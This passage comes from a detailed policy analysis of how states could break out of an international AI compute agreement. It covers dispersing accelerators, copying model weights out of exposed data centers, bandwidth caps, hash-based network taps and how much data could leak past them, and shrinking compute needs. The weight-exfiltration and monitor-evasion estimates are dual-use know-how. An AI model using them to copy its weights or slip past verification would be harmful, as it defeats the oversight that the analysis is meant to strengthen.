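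Dispersal lowers the chance of losing all capacity, but it doesn't increase the average share that survives if the rival's chance of finding each site stays the same. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each site, a fifth of the capacity survives on average, whether there are 5 sites or 500. But the chance of losing everything falls from 33 percent with 5 sites to about 1 in 70,000 with 50. This assumes that the rival finds each site independently, and a spy with the full list would remove that protection. Smaller sites should also be harder to find, which could matter more than their number.

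Extreme dispersal looks unattractive for training. On the table's pessimistic trend, 500 sites would waste about 70 percent of the compute even without an attack. Google's results suggest that the loss may be much smaller, and nearby sites could share a fast link and train as one. Even so, Epoch AI sees little benefit in using more than 1,000 very small sites, except perhaps to conceal them. About 50 sites looks more sensible, and each would be large enough to train with the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of as few as 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, such a group would need only 10 megawatts.

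The links and shared services remain weak points. In a ring of sites, one cut fiber leaves all the sites connected, though traffic may be slower, and a second cut splits them into two groups. Ordinary training would stop until engineers rerouted the traffic or restarted with fewer sites. DiLoCo sites could continue alone for a while, but their models would drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* warns that even DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges are vulnerable to slow workers and brief failures. If planes carried drives between sites once a day, each site would train for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the example.

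The syncer needs no accelerators, so a government could keep spare copies in several places. The power supply is harder to duplicate, because fifty sites may depend on only a few regional grids. A rival could attack large substations or gas pipelines instead of the sites. Sites with their own generators would withstand this better, but they would need fuel.

### How long dispersal takes

If the sites already have accelerators and good network links, the remaining work is mostly software. Engineers have to adapt the training code and check that a small model trains properly before starting the full run. One to three months seems reasonable for this work, though a developer that already trains across several campuses might need only weeks.

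A party to a vulnerability agreement would usually have to move its accelerators before it could train across many sites. If the new halls were already finished, the move would take five to eight weeks, by the earlier estimate. Moving to many halls at once would require more crews but not necessarily more time. With time allowed for tests and late arrivals, a first training run across 50 sites could begin after two to four months.

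Ordinary data centers are an imperfect substitute for such halls. Many supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts to each rack, while the newest AI racks draw about 130. Older servers fit more easily. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. A government could therefore disperse its older chips first and leave the newest ones exposed until better sites were ready.

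If the sites don't exist, construction takes up most of the breakout time. Building fifty 20-megawatt sites would probably take about a year, with a range of six months to two and a half years. Each site is easier to connect to the grid than a single large campus, and Epoch AI reports that American requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. But together the sites still need a gigawatt's worth of transformers and cooling equipment, and some of the 50 projects will run late. The one-year estimate assumes emergency powers. Berg and Ho note that developers usually consider 16 months very impressive for a project like Colossus.

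The government could start training before all 50 sites were working. Google's researchers added groups of accelerators partway through a training run without harming the model. In one test, they temporarily increased the number of groups from 4 to 16, and training took 38 percent less time. The government could therefore begin when perhaps 15 sites were working, several months before the rest were ready, though a rival would then have only those 15 to destroy.

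## Copying model weights out of reach

A government can copy a frontier model out of an exposed data center in as little as a minute or two, or at most a few days. No rival could react that fast, so a vulnerability agreement can't depend on destroying a model before its owner saves it. But running the copy requires accelerators, and a government that has lost most of its accelerators can run it only on a small scale.

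### How long copying takes

The time needed to send weights over a network is

copying time = parameters × bits per parameter / bandwidth.

Each parameter is one weight. Developers usually use 16 bits for most weights during training, but they often run the finished model with 8 or even 4, which reduces accuracy only slightly. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

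| Connection speed | 8 bits per parameter (1 terabyte) | Compressed to 610 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 49 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 56 days |

These sizes match a real model, Mistral Large 4. The French company Mistral AI released its weights for anyone to download on 29 October 2026. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives the model about 1.05 trillion parameters. The 8-bit version is just over a terabyte and the 4-bit version about 610 gigabytes. Volunteers have compressed it to 298 gigabytes, but nobody seems to have measured how much worse it performs as a result. Most frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but copying even a ten-trillion-parameter model would take only 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

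Besides the weights, a government would want to save the training text, the code and a full checkpoint, which it needs to resume an unfinished training run. In a common setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for this model. Sending that at 1 gigabit per second takes 31 hours. Twenty trillion tokens of training text at four bytes each would add 80 terabytes and another week, but the code would add very little.

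The whole collection would also fit on four large hard drives, which a courier could carry in a backpack. Filling the drives might take a day or two, and a flight to almost anywhere takes less than a day. A limit on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying drives out, so Plan A also has guards search people.

### What the copy is worth without compute

A copy of the weights preserves what the model could already do, but it helps the government train a successor only if the government also has accelerators, training data, code and experienced staff. The data and code can be copied with the weights, but staff are harder to move, as they were when the Soviet Union evacuated the tank factory Plant No. 183 in 1941.

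Losing the code would matter less under Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers would have to publish their training recipes but could keep their weights private. Each side would therefore know how to build the other's models, and each would still have its own lawful ones. A defector that saved a lawful model would gain little over its rival. Saving a model that the defector had improved in violation of the agreement would be more dangerous, because the rival would have nothing to match it.

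### Accelerators for one copy and for thousands

Running a single copy mostly requires enough memory to hold the weights. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model's 4-bit version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 accelerators, whereas Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips. One copy therefore needs about a thousandth of the hardware used to train it. Mistral's own examples all use eight GPUs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. For the model's smaller predecessor, Mistral AI's documentation, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, recommends one server with eight H200s. Engineers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, got Mistral Large 4 running on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read but too slow for much serious work.

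A group of accelerators can load the weights once and then work on many tasks at the same time, so running thousands of copies doesn't take thousands of times as many accelerators. The useful measure is how many tokens the group generates per second. Using figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 H100-generation accelerators, including those that read the incoming text, could generate 385,000 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second per task, that is enough for about 9,600 tasks at once.

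Nvidia claims far more for its newer racks, over five million tokens per second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, which would be 125,000 tasks. Nvidia sells these racks, so its claim may be optimistic. Both figures also probably suit short conversations better than research. A model working for days on one problem keeps a long history in memory, so each accelerator can run fewer tasks. The last column therefore allows for ten times as many accelerators as DeepSeek's figures imply.

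| Simultaneous tasks | Nvidia's claim, newer chips | DeepSeek's rate, older chips | Older chips, long research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 accelerators | 270 accelerators | 2,700 accelerators |
| 100,000 | 440 accelerators | 2,700 accelerators | 27,000 accelerators |

Even 2,700 older accelerators draw only about 4 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers can supply. If a government already had them installed somewhere safe, the copied model could be running there within days.

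Under Plan A, up to 1.5 percent of chips could go untraced and be used to run a copied model. In a country with five million H100-equivalents, that would be 75,000, enough for about 280,000 long research tasks. A hidden cluster that received a copy of an advanced model could skip the training, so it might produce a decisive advantage much sooner than the decade or more that the AI Futures Project estimates for untraced chips.

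A copy could also run on hardware that the deal leaves alone. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes this hardware as "cold storage", with each country's share fixed at its pre-deal level of 80 percent of the total for the United States and 8 percent for China. If the deal collapsed, an American copy would have ten times as much of this hardware to run on as a Chinese one.

### Rebuilding with a surviving copy

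A saved model is mainly a useful product as long as people do most AI research, but if models do most of it, a government can also use the saved model in place of human researchers to rebuild the program.

Suppose a government trained its best model on 100,000 accelerators in 100 days, and an attack then destroyed all but 10,000 of them. Training the model again would take about 1,000 days. If a copy of the weights survived, the government wouldn't have to retrain, and as soon as the remaining accelerators were running, it could have them working on about 37,000 research tasks.

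Those tasks would go more slowly than research before the attack, but perhaps not in proportion to the hardware lost. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times faster. If the same rule holds in reverse, a program that loses 90 percent of its compute runs at a fifth of its former speed, and one that loses 99 percent runs at a twenty-fifth. With a 99 percent loss, a final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken two weeks would take about a year. The rule is a forecaster's estimate for a kind of research that hardly exists yet, so it could be badly wrong. Still, it explains why Forethought worries about a defector sending its weights and research findings abroad just before its data centers are destroyed.

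A surviving copy of the weights is much less help in replacing hardware. It might design better chips or plan new factories, but someone still has to build and run the factories, and a rival can see and attack them.

### How soon a copy falls behind

The opposing view is that a model without much compute quickly becomes obsolete, because its weights stay the same while rivals train better models. If an American model stopped improving, its estimated seven-month lead over Chinese models would be gone within a year.

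Using the copy for research might not prevent this, because many ideas in AI can only be properly tested in large experiments. A commenter in the online discussion *ai 2040 plan a* estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. One commenter's estimate is weak evidence, but the general point is plausible. A government with 10,000 accelerators could test many ideas on small models and still not know which work on a large one. On the other hand, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a small cluster becomes more useful over time.

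Forethought suggests that governments could make copies less useful. Licensed projects could favor algorithms that work well only at large scale, and developers could tailor their software so closely to the licensed hardware that it runs very inefficiently on anything else. This might work against a small group with a stolen file. But a government that had helped design the licensed hardware would find it easier to adapt the software, and it might have kept some of that hardware.

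How long the copy stays valuable depends largely on how much compute the rival keeps. Suppose the two sides began with equal compute, and the rival attacks, keeping all of its own data centers and leaving the defector with 1 percent of its compute. The defector now does research at about a twenty-fifth of the rival's speed, so a lead equal to six months of the rival's work would disappear in a little over six months. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the rival loses most of its compute too. Both sides then do research slowly, and the defector's lead could last for years.

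### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest way to slow copying over a network is to cap the bandwidth of the connections out of the site. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the American AI safety institute MIRI, notes that Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its model weights from thieves, which makes caps the most mature of these methods. They are also the easiest for a secretive government to accept, because they restrict how much data leaves and how fast without examining the content.

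A busy data center has to send out a lot of data, so its connection is fast enough to copy out the weights quickly. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 accelerators serving customers would send about 600 gigabits per second. At that speed, a terabyte of weights takes 13 seconds. Most of the traffic is labels, because a common format adds about 250 bytes of them to each token. Without the labels, the text would need only about 5 gigabits per second, but that is still enough to copy out the weights in half an hour.

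The cap would have to be about 13 kilobits per second for copying a terabyte to take 20 years. That is enough for the output of roughly 20 tasks, so it could suit a site that trains models and keeps its results inside, but not one that serves customers. The developer could serve customers from another site, but the weights would then have to be there too. Larger models would make the problem easier, because a file 100 times as large permits a cap 100 times as high.

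The other side could also check the content sent over monitored links by using network taps, devices that copy traffic without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates that the hardware to tap all traffic in and out of a large AI data center would cost about $885,000, or around 0.01 percent of the cost of Colossus, even if the traffic were 100 times his estimate. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading. But taps have not been proven between rival states, and Cankaya considers the amount of data that could get past them unnoticed the most important unknown.

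Governments would hardly let a rival read everything that leaves their data centers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data. The scheme would work like this:

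1. A device at the edge of the site calculates a hash for each block of outgoing data and sends only the hash to the auditor.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator gives the data to a secure computing facility that shows the auditor only the result.
5. The facility checks that the data match the hash, then runs the declared model again to see whether it produces the same output.

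If the operator had sent out its weights in plain form, it would have to explain a block of data that no declared task could have produced. Refusing to hand over the data would also be suspicious. But if an auditor asks for the data a month after it was sent, the audit can show that something improper left the site only after the copy has been elsewhere for a month.

The storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator of 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes for a year's traffic, which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The scheme is still only a design. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device, and they leave the physical monitoring of the site to others.

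The scheme also has a leak that better hashing would not fix. Accelerators don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation, so the checking facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough for a terabyte in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. Cankaya's rough estimate for a tightly controlled link is only 100 bits per second, at which a terabyte would take 2,500 years. The scheme's protection against copying could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent, and nobody has yet tested which estimate is closer to what a real data center would achieve.

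Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious, concluding that states could probably evade chip-based monitoring and network taps until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could begin sooner, and might also help catch someone smuggling out model weights on a drive. The study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover a copy running on a few hundred.

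### When a state copies its own model

Companies developed most of these defenses to prevent theft. An outside thief has to get into the system, find the weights and send them out while the people running the system try to stop him. A bandwidth cap slows the transfer, which gives those people time to notice it and cut the connection.

A state that wants to copy its own model employs the people with access to the weights, or can order the company that employs them to cooperate. It controls the guards, the cables and the building plans, and it may already have lawful backups outside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat, since the auditor is trying to keep the operator from communicating secretly with its own machines. Their device can monitor only the cables that run through it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore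 proposes combining network taps with physical monitoring, a ban on other outside connections, and checks that wipe the machines' memory.

The state could also give up on secrecy, send the auditors home, remove the cap and copy everything in an afternoon. But moving the accelerators takes weeks, so the rival would learn of the breakout while most of them were still exposed.

Putting data centers on foreign soil would give their owner some of the obstacles a thief faces in copying out model weights. If American data centers were in Mongolia, the Mongolian government could control the cables and roads out of the site. It could delay a shipment of drives or limit the connection without US permission. But American staff would still run the machines, and the developers would need access to their own models for ordinary work.

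### Copies made before the agreement

A government can delete a model in front of inspectors and still have copies elsewhere, and no test of the deleted copy would reveal them. Uranium is easier to track because inspectors can weigh it, and a kilogram that leaves one store has to turn up in another. Mistral couldn't recall the published weights of Mistral Large 4 even if every government asked it to. Unpublished models may also be impossible to recall, because companies run them in several data centers and keep backups.

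Any copies made before the agreement would also be legal. Negotiations would probably last months, which gives each government plenty of time to store copies in a vault. Treaty drafters should therefore assume that every party keeps every model it had on the day of signing, which makes the breakout time by copying zero for those models.

Drafters have more influence over later models, especially if monitoring covers them from the start of training. It would still be hard to prove that no copy had left, so the agreement would have to rely mostly on controlling the accelerators. The possibility of hidden copies also limits what mutually assured compute destruction can achieve. Kokotajlo describes the parties as going back to where they were in 2029 if they destroy their new compute, but this would be true only of their hardware, because they could keep the models they had trained in the meantime.

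## How better algorithms shrink the compute that must be protected

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a defector can get by with a smaller protected site each year. At the rates they have measured, a project that fills 180 megawatts of racks today might need only 5 to 20 megawatts in two years. A treaty that covers only sites above a certain size would have to keep lowering that threshold. A defector that has to keep up with an advancing frontier might not get by with a smaller site, because the compute needed at the frontier has been rising.

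Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the need falls by a factor *a* each year, then

compute needed after t years = original compute / a^t.

If algorithms improve 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because most estimates also include gains from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead. As an example, it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute but scores far higher on the MMLU knowledge test.

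### How fast the need falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 200 models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training text and the year. In this equation, a later year has the same effect as a larger model and more text. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, so it fell roughly threefold a year. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason or use tools.

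Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The value of k is the weak point because it comes from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x.

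MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed. The compute required falls 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x a year on an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line. The author's overall guess is 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

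The individual lines vary from 2x to almost 30,000x. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had made later ones look too good. The author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, which lowered the weighted average to 44x but left the median at 16x. The critic also suspected developers of training newer models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. For one particular score, the author forecast a fall of about 20x over the next year, and the critic forecast about 13x.

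MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reach a capability that already exists. They can train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute used for the larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models that they knew were distilled. Harder performance targets also make better algorithms look more important, because older methods might need enormous amounts of compute to reach them, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition.

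*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that the compute large developers needed to reach a modest score on a harder version of MMLU fell 50-fold in about two years, or by a factor of six to seven a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

Catch-up is the right measure for a capability that already exists, because a defector can learn from every model it can obtain. That makes 6x to 16x more realistic than 3x. If nobody has reached the capability yet, the defector has no stronger model to copy from, and 3x to 6x seems a safer estimate.

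### Whether small projects get the same gains

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations but improves it 1,000-fold in a run of 10²⁵.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved only a little, but the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023 and estimated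 a total gain since 2012 of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs. In very small runs, the total gain may have been only 20x.

Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

A hidden 20-megawatt site is small by the standards of 2026, but it would still be large enough to get the full benefit of the Transformer. It could hold about 11,000 modern accelerators. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, together they would perform about 10²⁶ in 100 days, more than 7,000 times the compute of the run that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The site would miss out only on future algorithms that need even larger runs.

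It is hard to predict whether future algorithms will need larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing. But it suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. If a treaty held compute fixed for years, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and a defector could use those algorithms too.

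### A 180-megawatt project two years later

The 100,000 accelerators in the relocation example sit in racks that draw 180 megawatts, not counting cooling. The table shows what a government would need two years later to train an equally capable model in the same time on the same chips.

| | Today | After two years at 3x | At 6x | At 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the racks | 180 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 5 megawatts | 0.7 megawatts |
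| Accelerators | 100,000 | 11,100 | 2,800 | 390 |
| Racks | 1,390 | 155 | 39 | 6 |
| Armada modules, at 40 racks each | 35 | 4 | 1 | 1, mostly empty |
| Truckloads | 140 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Power per site if spread over 50 sites | 3.6 megawatts | 400 kilowatts | 100 kilowatts | 14 kilowatts |

At 60x, the whole project would fit in half a rack, which mostly shows how risky it is to extend the highest estimate over two years.

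The smaller projects could fit in far more buildings. Few empty halls have 200 megawatts of power and cooling, but many industrial sites already have 20 megawatts of power, and six racks could go into an ordinary data center after some work on the cooling. With such a site, the breakout time could come close to the five to eight weeks needed to move into a finished hall. Dispersal also becomes less useful, since at 6x each of the 50 sites would have less than one rack.

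A government doesn't have to wait two years before it starts. It can build while the need falls, and the breakout is complete when its protected capacity meets the need. Suppose the first protected racks start running after six months, and the government adds 5 megawatts a month from then on. Without algorithmic progress, it would reach 180 megawatts after 42 months. With progress, the two lines meet much earlier:

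- at 3x a year, after 15 months, with 45 megawatts
- at 6x, after 12 months, with 30 megawatts
- at 16x, after just under 10 months, with 19 megawatts

In this example, even the slowest rate saves 27 months, and the fastest saves only about five more. For a slow construction project, then, whether progress continues at all matters more than which estimate is right. The government would have to keep finding or obtaining better algorithms during the breakout.

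A smaller project saves less time if the site must be newly excavated. A 20-megawatt project needs a tunnel about 110 meters long instead of one kilometer, and a crew could dig it from a single face in about a month. But the rock surveys and access tunnels would take nearly as long as before. Fitting out the site would also be faster, so the total might fall from the 18 months estimated earlier to about a year.

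Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run finished models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling cost of running models whose weights are public and divides out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the resulting efficiency gain as about 3x a year. At that rate, if a copied model needs 27,000 older accelerators for 100,000 long research tasks, an equally capable successor two years later would need only 3,000.

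### Better chips

Better chips also reduce the power a project needs, but this gain is separate from that of better algorithms and has different limits. Gundlach and colleagues put Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, at 32x over ten years, or about 1.4x a year. If the work done per watt improves at that rate, the power needed halves every two years. After two years, the 20-megawatt project would need 10 megawatts, and the 5-megawatt project would need 2.5.

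A defector can download a better algorithm, but it has to obtain better chips physically. If it loses its suppliers when it breaks the agreement, it can use only the chips it already has. Treaty drafters can therefore limit the gains from better chips by controlling deliveries. They should also set compute limits in H100-equivalents, because a limit in megawatts would allow about 40 percent more computing each year as operators replaced their chips.

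### When the frontier keeps moving

The falling compute requirements are for a fixed capability. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals needs as much compute as the best current model requires, and that amount has been rising. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early and late models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a slower growth rate of 4.1x a year for notable models in general.

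If its compute grows 4.1x a year, a frontier project that uses 180 megawatts today would need about 3,000 megawatts in two years on the same chips. By then, a defector with a hidden 20-megawatt site could train a model as good as today's best, but that model would be two years behind the frontier.

Staying at the frontier also takes more than one big training run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on R&D compute. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments and failed attempts. A defector could skip these if it were repeating a known method, but not if it were looking for a new one.

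This is a good argument against treating every small cluster as a breakout, but it is weaker if the prize is superintelligence. Superintelligence is also a fixed level of capability, though nobody has reached it or knows how much compute it would take. Suppose it would take an 18,000-megawatt project with today's algorithms. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, the requirement would fall to 20 megawatts in a little over six years. At 6x a year, it would take just under four. If both sides raced and used more compute every year, they would probably reach superintelligence long before a 20-megawatt project could. A treaty that held the declared projects back for a decade would give a small hidden project time to catch up.

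### Freezing capability or letting it grow

Treaties that freeze capability are the most vulnerable to better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. They note that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor falls at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous.

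They would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms too, which they admit is controversial. They expect verification to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Freezing compute without restricting research would slow progress but not stop it. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has recently risen by 0.55 points a year on their scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With fixed compute, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5).

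Under an agreement that lets capability grow, such as Plan A, better algorithms also help the declared projects. A hidden site that can train last year's best model gives its owner little that it couldn't get lawfully. A defector needs enough compute to overtake the declared projects, and that amount rises as they grow. But the growth is safe only if governments keep the declared projects below the capability level they consider dangerous. A defector that ignores this limit needs less compute each year to cross it, as it would under a freeze.

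### What publishing the algorithms does

The training recipes published under Plan A would reduce the compute a defector needs, especially if its own developers were behind. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry and methods private to one company contributed about equally to the gains in smaller models. If that split applies to the 50-fold fall they measured, each kind of method accounted for about a 7-fold fall. A government with only the shared methods would then need 26 megawatts for work that once took 180, and one with both kinds would need less than 4.

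A government whose companies lead the field would gain less from publication, because it already knows their private methods. Publication would also give those methods to its rivals, so the government would lose much of the advantage that might have made a breakout worthwhile.

Publishing the best algorithms also helps the treaty's inspectors estimate how much a defector could do with 20 megawatts. They can train a model with those algorithms and measure the result, rather than guess as they would have to if the algorithms were secret. A defector might still have a better method of its own, but it would have to find it without the wider field's help.

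### How often to revise the thresholds

Treaty drafters can work out how often to revise a compute threshold by deciding how far out of date they will let it get. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, the threshold will be too high by a factor of m after ln m / ln a years.

| Fall in the compute needed | Threshold twice too high after | Ten times too high after |
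|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6x a year | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10x a year | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 16x a year | 3 months | 10 months |

An annual review would be too slow for a freeze at any of these rates, unless the first threshold had a large safety margin. If algorithms improved 6x a year, a 36x margin would last two years, but it would bring many harmless sites under inspection from the start.

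Governments could hardly renegotiate a treaty every four months, so the reductions should be automatic. Cutting the threshold by a little over a third each quarter would match a 6x annual fall in the compute needed. A technical body could check the rate every six months and change the schedule if the evidence changed. It would also need the power to act immediately after a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, more than a year's progress even at 6x a year.

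Under an agreement that lets capability grow, a yearly review of the threshold for gaining a lead would probably be enough, because the declared projects would be growing too. The threshold for any capability that the parties had agreed not to develop would still need the faster schedule. Where the two thresholds differ, inspectors should use the lower one.

Automatic cuts can't continue for long. At 6x a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 after 19 months, and at 3x after two and a half years. A 20-megawatt threshold would last longer, but at 6x it would fall to about half a megawatt after two years, and inspectors might no longer be able to find every site that size. From then on, the parties would have to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or let the declared projects advance far enough that a small hidden one could not overtake them.

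## Permitted preparations that shorten a later breakout

A government that spends years on lawful preparations could move 100,000 accelerators underground in five to eight weeks. Without them, the same project would take about two years. Faster digging or trucking would save far less time. Governments and companies already make most of the useful preparations for ordinary reasons.

### Nuclear hedging

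Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Part of his answer was nuclear hedging, in which a state stays within the rules but keeps the plants, materials and skills to build a weapon fairly quickly. Levite warned that some states might later abandon their restraint.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang writes that some states hedge in case they lose an ally, and others because their leaders cannot agree to build a weapon. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that the ability to build a bomb can deter rivals before any bomb exists, though it can also provoke them. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe finds that this ability works best as a bargaining tool at a moderate level, because a state needs enough of it to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but not so much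 that others stop believing its promise not to.

Iran's stored centrifuges show how much time a permitted stock can save. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept about 5,000 older centrifuges enriching uranium and stored most of the rest at Natanz, where inspectors monitored them. From January 2016, the stored centrifuges included about 1,000 IR-2ms, a newer model that enriches roughly as much uranium as four older ones. Reinstalling the IR-2ms would have raised Iran's enrichment capacity by about 80 percent and cut its breakout time from 12 months to between six and seven, not counting the time needed to install them. By 2021, after the United States had withdrawn from the deal, Iran was running about 1,000 IR-2ms at Natanz.

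### Preparations for an AI breakout

The time savings below follow from the earlier estimates for relocation, tunnels and dispersal, except the fiber figure, which is a guess. Each saving applies only if the missing item would otherwise have delayed the project. The innocence ranking is a judgment, where 1 is the most innocent.

| Preparation | Interval it removes | Time saved | Innocence rank and ordinary reason |
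|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cavern, drained and secured | Surveying, digging and lining | About 12 months | 7: storage or air-raid shelter |
| Spare grid connection, generators and cooling equipment | Waiting for power and cooling | About 6 months, or over two years if the alternative is a slow grid connection | 3: protection against power failure |
| Surveyed rock with an access tunnel | Work before the halls can be dug | Up to 6 months | 5: mining or hydropower |
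| Fiber between sites | Laying cable | Perhaps 6 months, but little where spare fiber exists | 2: ordinary data traffic |
| Stored modules | Fitting out a building | About 2 months, once power is available | 6: disaster relief or military use |
| Training software adapted to many sites | Rewriting and testing code | 1 to 3 months, for dispersal only | 1: access to more electricity |
| Reserve accelerators | Transit, and also restart if they are installed | 1 to 3 weeks in crates, 5 to 8 weeks if installed | 8: spare parts |
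| Rehearsed moves | Planning and early mistakes | 1 to 2 weeks | 4: disaster drills |

Spare power is the most troublesome preparation for a treaty because it saves a lot of time without looking suspicious. Caverns save more time, but a large, dry, empty one with road access does look suspicious.

Reserve accelerators are the hardest preparation to explain. An operator needs a few percent as spares, but one that left 100,000 accelerators idle would give up about $6 billion a year in revenue at the rental price used earlier. The reserve shortens a breakout by only weeks, but it would let the defector keep its declared data centers running during the breakout instead of taking accelerators from them and leaving empty racks that auditors could find.

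The time saved by each preparation can't just be added together, because some of the work can happen at the same time. Suppose a new site needs eight months to get power and seven months to get its modules, and the move then takes six weeks, for a total of nine and a half months. Storing modules in advance saves nothing, because the power still takes eight months. Arranging the power in advance saves only one month, because the modules still take seven. Doing both saves eight months. A treaty that restricted only spare power would therefore preserve the full nine and a half months, even if the government had stockpiled modules.

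### How preparation changes the estimate

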